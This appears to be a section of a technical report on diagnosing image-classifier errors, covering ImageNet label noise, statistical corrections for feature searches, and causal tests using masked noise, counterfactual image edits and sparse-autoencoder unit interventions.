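Even so, label errors are more common among the harder images. Guo's test included 66 publicly released classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, and all 66 got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of the images that the annotators could decide on, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labeled object. An analyst who picks the hardest images to study the models' weaknesses would therefore mostly be studying problems with the labels.

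CIFAR-10 has far fewer wrong labels, about 0.8%. Mislabeled images made up 5.0% to 6.5% of the apparent errors of classifiers that were 92% to 94.5% accurate. But one of the strictest tests, which used more accurate classifiers, left 13 images, and 7 of them were mislabeled.

### Wrong and overlapping labels in ImageNet

Guo used the relabeling from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the ImageNet objects that a viewer notices immediately. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet object. A third of the images show objects from several classes.

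When a picture shows several objects, its original label typically depends on the search term that found it. This casts doubt on an earlier finding by Wang, Moayeri and colleagues that models did much worse on images labeled "car wheel" when the body of the car was prominent. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that nearly every picture of a sports car also shows a car wheel. A model that answers "sports car" for such a picture is right, even if the picture is labeled "car wheel".

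Wrong labels are concentrated in certain classes. For Kisel and colleagues, an expert rechecked the validation labels of four kinds of animal and confirmed 44% for "weasel" but only 2% (one image out of 50) for "black-footed ferret". Most of the other 49 images showed domestic ferrets. Kisel and colleagues later compared classifiers and found that EVA-02 recognized 52% of the images labeled "weasel" but 100% of the weasels in the expert's relabeled set. Anyone looking for what makes weasels hard for EVA-02 would have been trying to explain labeling errors. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), an older audit of 269 wildlife classes, found that over 12% of the images were mislabeled, and over 90% in some classes.

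Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation images that are exact copies of training images but have different labels. Removing them raised EfficientNetV2's accuracy from 85.6% to 86.5%, so the copies (1.6% of the validation images) had accounted for about 8% of its errors.

### "Maillot", "monitor" and "tiger cat"

Three of the label groups with high error rates in Barlow's results belong to classes that these audits question. Singla and colleagues published the error rate in one leaf of each tree, and the rate in the other leaf follows from it:

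| Label group | Model | Flagged condition | Error rate with it | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillot | standard | water visible | 75.6% | 58.9% |
| Monitor | standard | few black rectangles | 60.6% | 28.9% |
| Tiger cat | standard | no close-up of a face | 87.5% | 36.9% |
| Tiger cat | robust | little green background | 87.9% | 22.5% |

Barlow's rules describe training images, while Volkov and colleagues relabeled only the validation set. The two sets can differ a lot. For example, training images labeled "canoe" mostly show canoes, but validation images with that label show only kayaks. The 2026 audit is therefore good evidence that class definitions overlap, but not good evidence of how many training labels are wrong.

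Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on the training images labeled "tiger cat". It classified 57.2% as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. Since it recognized 99.2% of the images labeled "tiger", the 23.8% is probably close to the real share of tigers among the "tiger cat" images.

The leaf without close-up faces held about 25% of the "tiger cat" images. If these are mostly the tigers, the rule has found label errors and shows little about how the model handles cats whose faces are hard to see. The similar size suggests this but doesn't prove it, and someone could check by looking through the leaf's roughly 330 images.

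The robust model's rule about green backgrounds raises a different problem. ImageNet takes its definitions from WordNet, a lexical database, which describes a tiger cat as having a striped coat and a tabby as having a coat "mottled with black". Many cats fit both descriptions. A model that has to choose between two names for the same animal may well use the background, so the rule could describe its behavior correctly. But collecting more varied pictures of tiger cats, as one participant in Singla and colleagues' study suggested, wouldn't make the two classes easier to tell apart.

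"Maillot" has a similar problem. Two classes have that name, and WordNet defines one as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the other as a woman's one-piece bathing suit. Volkov and colleagues treat swimsuit and maillot as near-synonyms. If the standard model predicted the bathing-suit class more often when water was visible, many of its "errors" would be correct descriptions of the picture. This possibility casts doubt on the explanation that water keeps the model from recognizing the garment.

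Monitors overlap with another class, "screen", and usually appear with other objects. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), an earlier relabeling, one image labeled "monitor" also has the labels "desk", "mouse", "computer keyboard" and "desktop computer", among others. The rule about black rectangles may partly describe pictures where the model predicted the class of another object on the desk. The confusion pairs would help distinguish likely label problems, such as monitors classified as screens or desktop computers, from real failures, such as monitors classified as microwaves.

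### Slice discovery with noisy labels

In the chest X-ray study that extended Domino, Liu and colleagues tested how well their method finds a failure caused by wrong labels. They flipped 30% of the positive training labels for frontal X-rays, which made the classifier worse at detecting abnormalities in that view. They then used the method to look for the affected images in the test set.

This was the hardest of the three tests. Selecting all the errors would have given a precision of 67.2%, the share that belonged to the affected group. Only three of the seven kinds of embedding did better, and the best, which combined the written report with metadata, reached 74.4%. With metadata alone, precision was 36.4%, and more than half of the runs produced no valid slice.

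Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to the mix of errors. The flipped labels also made the classifier worse on X-rays without abnormalities, and it made more errors on those than on the affected group, which made up 20% of the test set. The clustering favors large groups, so the clusters it formed around the few positive images were unstable. When the researchers raised the affected group's share to 30%, every embedding did better.

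Gannamaneni and colleagues studied noise in the features instead. Their method finds weak subgroups using attributes that CLIP assigns to each image, such as whether a person wears a hat. They tested it by simulating CLIP making more and more mistakes. When the attributes were mostly right, the method found essentially the same weak subgroups as with perfect attributes. Under heavy noise, one version found only a few of the weak subgroups, though most of those it reported were real. A second version found significantly more.

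Liu and colleagues corrupted the training labels, and Gannamaneni and colleagues corrupted the attributes. In both cases, the method could still rely on the test labels to identify errors, so neither experiment reproduces the problem of the mislabeled dog or tests how often wrong test labels lead slice discovery to a false explanation.

### Skin images that experts also get wrong

A label can be correct even when nobody can infer it from the picture. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five network designs to sort close-up images of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, the expected number of images misclassified by all five would have been at most about three.

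Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly:

| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that matched the label | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Agreement with the label (Cohen's kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |

Both kappas measure agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On the difficult images, the dermatologists' diagnoses were barely related to the labels. The researchers chose control images that were easy for all the networks, so the contrast would be smaller with a random control sample.

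Cino and colleagues doubt that wrong labels explain this result, though a similar result on ImageNet would suggest them. They could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. The labels contain information from the tissue that may not be visible in the photograph.

The paper's abstract calls image quality a primary driver of the errors, but its conclusion says that quality explains them in part. The dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as too blurred or poor to diagnose, so blur that severe can't account for most of the difficult cases. A search for features might still correctly link blur with error. The remedy would then be a sharper photograph or a tissue sample, since retraining can't recover details that the image doesn't contain.

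### Checking the labels

The first check is to have people relabel the images counted as errors, preferably without seeing the original label or the model's answer. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* reports that annotators tend to confirm a class suggested to them, although the size of this bias varies between datasets. The researchers collected at least 11 judgments per object, so their data also show where people disagree.

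Relabeling only the errors misses predictions that were counted as correct because they matched a wrong label. Kisel and colleagues found that EVA-02's accuracy was 90.1% with the original labels and 90.0% with corrected ones, but it was correct under both sets on only 84.4% of the images. More than half of its original errors disappeared under the corrected labels, and about as many new ones appeared. Some errors disappeared because the corrected scoring accepted any answer for images with no ImageNet object. An analyst who wants a reliable comparison should therefore also relabel a random sample of the images scored as correct.

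Relabeling can also introduce errors. When Kisel and colleagues had annotators review disputed images with a single label a second time, the annotators rejected the first pass's correction about half the time. Guo found that two complete relabelings of ImageNet disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of images.

AI models can reduce the work of checking labels by hand but not replace it. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had misclassified, 86% of the labels both models rejected were wrong, and these made up 68% of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult web photographs, the models caught only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

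The second check is to accept several correct labels, so that an answer counts as correct if it names any labeled object in the picture or uses an equivalent class name. A picture of a monitor on a desk then belongs to both the "monitor" and "desk" groups, and the answer "desk" no longer counts as an error for "monitor". Under this rule, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6% in Volkov and colleagues' test.

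Corrected labels have to replace the wrong ones, rather than be accepted alongside them. On part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because CLIP failed on them, Guo first added the corrected labels while still accepting the originals, which raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points. When he accepted only the classes that annotators had found in the image, the gain was 1.0 point, because the model also lost credit for naming objects that weren't there.

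Finally, the analyst should repeat the search for features with the corrected labels. In the leash example, the link in cat's label group then almost disappears. But some images are usually still hard to classify. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that, according to both relabelings, show only the labeled class. Other models were right on 22% of the full set and 44% of the verified images, so the verified images were still hard. However, 444 images spread over a thousand classes are too few to search class by class, so an analyst would have to collect and check more images of the classes being studied.

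## How can one test whether a flagged feature causes the errors?

If a search finds that a model fails to recognize purses more often when they have no buckle, the model may be relying on buckles. Purses without buckles may instead be softer and harder to recognize, or the link could be a coincidence.

How often two objects appear together in the training data also doesn't show whether a network relies on one to detect the other. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) trained networks to detect one object while varying how often a second object appeared with it. For 5 of 13 pairs, the networks showed little sign of relying on the second object even when the two almost always appeared together. Another network relied on people to detect toothbrushes, although people were no more common in pictures with toothbrushes than in other pictures.

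### Chance findings

Barlow covers 2,048 features in each of 1,000 classes, or about two million possible links for each grouping. If none were real and an analyst accepted every link with a p-value below 5%, we would expect about 102,000 false findings.

Barlow's thresholds offer some protection, and they offer more when the group is larger. Suppose a class has 50 validation images, 15 of them errors, and the analyst splits the images in half by each feature's activation. A feature unrelated to error has about a 6% chance of putting at least 11 of the 15 errors in the same half, which is enough to pass both thresholds. We would therefore expect about 127 unrelated features to pass in each such class. With 1,300 images and the same error rate, almost none would pass.

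The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted p-value by the number of tests. For two million tests, 5% becomes about 0.0000024%, which requires a gap of roughly 5.6 standard deviations. The gap for purses in Barlow's results was about eight. This correction keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, at the cost of rejecting many real links. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

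$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

With $q$ = 10%, at most about a tenth of the accepted links should be false on average, if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

Searches over combinations of attributes need even more care. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) used a GPT model to tag pictures of five kinds of bear, then examined combinations of three tags shared by at least ten images. A combination counted as an error slice if the classifier's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its average. This gave 1,086 slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model that links pictures and text. The ResNet18 was 78% accurate on separate test images. At that accuracy, a random set of ten images would qualify about 5% of the time, so some of the smallest slices are probably due to chance.

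The simplest safeguard is to search for rules in one set of images and test the surviving rules on another. An analyst with ten surviving rules then has to correct for only ten tests. Finding enough images is difficult. If purses in ImageNet's validation set had the same error rates as in training (42% with a weak buckle signal and 21% otherwise), a test on 50 images would confirm the difference only about half the time, even without correction for multiple tests.

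Testing on held-out images also can't distinguish a cause from features that occur alongside it. If bags without buckles tend to be soft, they will tend to be soft in the held-out images too.

### Do people's descriptions hold up?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can turn slices into correct statements about a model. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize objects in COCO photographs and picked five classes: airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four slices per class, 40 in total, and the researchers added 20 sets of randomly chosen misses for comparison. All the images came from label groups, meaning they contained the object, so the study is about explanations of misses.

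Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of these 20-image sets and described where they thought the model did badly. One answer was "broccoli on pizza". This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each set.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find images of the class that fit the description, confirmed up to 40 by hand and measured the model's accuracy on them. They called the hypothesis correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on the class. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses.

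| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |

Descriptions fit significantly more images for both Domino and PlaneSpot than for random misses, but only Domino had a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses. Those shares may all be somewhat too high, because the accuracy for each class came from the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of" that class, and such typical images are probably easier to classify than average.

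The number of images that fit a description did not predict whether it was correct. Of the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from those two methods.

Suppose a model misses 10% of all giraffes, and also 10% of the 200 giraffes that stand behind trees. A method that looks for similar errors could return those 20 misses as a slice. "Giraffes behind trees" would describe every image in the slice, even though the model does no worse on giraffes behind trees than on other giraffes.

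Participants also often described the same slice differently. Three people saw each slice from Domino or PlaneSpot. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of these slices, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%.

Barlow's leaves include correctly classified images, which avoids the giraffe problem, but people can still misread what a unit responds to. An analyst can check their interpretation as Johnson and colleagues did, by collecting images of purses with and without visible buckles, without using the unit to select them, and comparing the error rates of the two groups.

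### Adding noise to part of a picture

To find out whether the buckle itself matters, the analyst has to change it while leaving the rest of the picture alone.

Singla and Feizi tried this by adding noise to the 65 training images they had collected for each feature. They used the unit's heatmap as a mask $m$, with values near 1 where the unit responded and near 0 elsewhere. The altered image was

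$$x+\sigma\,(z\odot m),$$

where $x$ is the original, $z$ is random noise and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. They set the strength $\sigma$ to 0.25, which leaves the contents easy for a person to recognize.

A standard ResNet-50's accuracy on drakes fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise covered any of the spurious features, such as water, but by at most 4.6 points when it covered a core feature, such as the bird's head. Drakes were an extreme case, since across all 232 classes, four networks from 2021 or earlier lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones.

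Noise weakens the evidence from the water, but it also adds a grainy texture, which might raise the score of some other class. The heatmaps are imprecise, so some of the noise may fall on the duck. A feature with a larger heatmap also gets more noise in total, although Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the average amounts of noise similar.

They chose noise over black patches because the networks had never trained on pictures with black patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) supports this concern with examples of convolutional networks that misclassified an image no matter which small part was covered. Neuhaus and colleagues add that covering only an object's pixels leaves its outline visible, while a box large enough to hide the outline can cover much of the picture.

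Making the same change elsewhere in the image, as a control, helps with all of these problems. Sharma did this in the aircraft study. Blurring the area around a unit's strongest response changed the predicted class for 22.0% of images, while blurring a random area of similar size changed it for 4.5%. Without the control, an analyst might have attributed the whole 22.0% to the feature.

### Collars on ridgebacks and on other dogs

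All the pictures in the noise test were labeled with the class in question. The drake result therefore suggests that the model may miss a drake without ordinary-looking water around it, but doesn't show whether the model would predict "drake" for water without a drake. One should change images of the class to test an explanation of misses, and images of other classes to test an explanation of false alarms.

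Take the Rhodesian ridgeback and its collar. Suppose we have 200 photographs of ridgebacks with collars, of which the model recognizes 180, and 200 photographs of similar breeds without collars, of which it classifies 10 as ridgebacks. We edit the collars out of the first set and into the second:

| Number classified as ridgeback | Before the edit | After, if collars don't matter | After, if the model needs collars to recognize ridgebacks | After, if collars trigger false alarms |
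|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgebacks, collar removed | 180 | 180 | 120 | 180 |
| Other dogs, collar added | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

A model could also show both effects, as in the earlier bird feeder example. One can also reverse the edits by adding collars to ridgebacks the model missed and removing collars from other dogs.

If neither edit changed the model's predictions, the correlation Barlow found between missing collars and false alarms could still be real, but it would only reflect which dogs in the dataset wear collars.

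False alarms are better tested on all the dogs that aren't ridgebacks than on only those the model wrongly called ridgebacks. If the test only removes collars from the wrongly called dogs, every image starts with the answer "ridgeback", so any disturbance, even a clumsy repainting of the neck, can only move answers away from it. With all the non-ridgebacks, answers can change in both directions. In the last column of the table, the increase from 10 to 40 might consist of 35 dogs that became "ridgeback" and 5 that stopped being "ridgeback". If collars had no effect, we would expect about equal numbers of each, and a difference of 30 is nearly five standard deviations from zero. A control edit, such as repainting the fur on the neck, shows how much of the difference comes from editing alone.

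### People and tennis rackets

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar came closest to testing both kinds of error. They studied a ResNet-18 trained on COCO and divided the images into the four sets from the "A or B" example: those with both a tennis racket and a person, only a racket, only a person, or neither.

The network detected 86.6% of rackets when a person was in the picture and 41.2% when nobody was. When the researchers covered the people with gray boxes in images that had both a person and a racket, the network's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. Covering one object changed the answer about another only 10% of the time on average, so the boxes themselves can't explain most of the effect. They might explain some of it, since 63% is more than the 45-point gap in detection between natural photographs with and without people.

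Accuracy on images without rackets was only half a percentage point lower when a person was present. This small difference still matters because people appear in about half of COCO's images and rackets in only 3%. In 10,000 images, these rates give roughly 42 missed rackets and 26 false alarms, all 26 in images with people.

Barlow's thresholds would have rejected this feature in both groupings, so a search for features linked to error would have overlooked the dependence that the edit revealed. About 99% of the images with rackets also show people, so only around 4% of the misses are in images without people, far below the required 20%. Nearly all the images in the prediction group also show people, so the error rate among those with people is almost the same as the base error rate.

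Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar also measured the effects of edits in other directions to check their repairs, including adding the second object to pictures that had neither, but they always grouped the images by true label. Nobody seems to have tested explanations from both label groups and prediction groups by changing the features, either on these older networks or on newer ones.

### Edited and generated images

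Instead of covering a collar with a gray box, an image generator can replace it with fur. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a text-to-image model to add or remove single attributes, such as bangs or makeup on a face, and records how a classifier's score changes. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) applies the same idea to a network that estimates a number from a face. The researchers suspected that glasses affected the estimate, so they used an image editor to repaint the area around the eyes with the prompt "a person wearing glasses" and compared the estimates before and after.

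Generators often change more than the intended attribute, which weakens this approach. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace part of the problem to a common technique that applies one strength setting to every attribute, which can exaggerate attributes that should have stayed the same. They propose a separate setting for each group of attributes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) warns that the spurious features most closely tied to a label are the most likely to change by accident, and its method penalizes such changes.

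This is a problem here because the analyst wants to test features that are closely tied to a class. If a generator has learned that ridgebacks usually wear collars, adding a collar to another dog might also make its coat more like a ridgeback's, and the classifier's answer could change because of the coat. It helps to restrict the edit to the neck, and to ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to name the breed before and after the edit.

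For false alarms, an analyst can sometimes avoid editing images by finding real photographs that contain the feature but not the object, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with bird feeders. These photographs show directly that the model makes the mistake, but bird feeders usually appear in gardens, and only an edit can separate the effect of the feeder from that of the garden.

### Changing a unit inside the network

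One can also change the unit's activation instead of the image. In Barlow's robust ResNet-50, the class scores are weighted sums of the activations, so the effect can be calculated directly. Setting unit $j$ from $r_j$ to zero changes the lead of the predicted class $p$ over the true class $t$ by $-(w_{p,j}-w_{t,j})\,r_j$. This isn't possible for the standard ResNet-50, because the features belong to a different network and the standard one may have no matching unit.

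Sparse autoencoders can avoid this problem because researchers can train them on the classifier's own activations. Sharma set each of eight chosen units to zero across the whole image, and the predicted class never changed. The score of the true class fell by 0.098 on average, compared with 4.5 when Sharma blurred the surrounding area. Both tests used the 50 image patches that activated each unit most. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over many units, so switching off one leaves most of it in place. If so, switching off a unit can have almost no effect even when the visual attribute it responds to matters a great deal.

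A large effect would also need checking, because changing a unit can disturb unrelated parts of the representation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) switches off a unit and divides the drop in the feature it should represent by the average change in all other features. A ratio near 1 means the intervention changed the target feature about as much as it changed the others on average.

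The analyst also has to know what the unit responds to, and a heatmap of where it is most active can be misleading. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "despair" unit in a CLIP model. The unit was most active on a patch of empty floor, but a combination of spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture activated it, so blurring the floor would have been the wrong test. Han, Kim and Kwak inspected 100 units in each layer by hand, and in one late layer about 14% were most active somewhere other than the part of the image that caused the activation.

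*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) turns a unit up or down and reconstructs the image from the changed activations to show what the unit represents. The photographs that most activated one unit all showed birds with pale tails, many of them in flight. Turning the unit up made the tail whiter, which suggested that it represented color rather than flight. The reconstructions also slightly improved GPT-5.6-Terra's predictions of which of two new photographs would activate a unit more. On one set of bird photographs, its accuracy rose from 73.0% with example images alone to 74.8% with both example images and reconstructions.

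These interventions don't always change a unit's activation as intended. When Gu and colleagues tried to turn units up or down, the activation moved in the right direction 64.4% of the time for units that describe a small patch and 87.0% for units that describe the whole image. An analyst should therefore check the unit's new activation before concluding anything from the model's answer.
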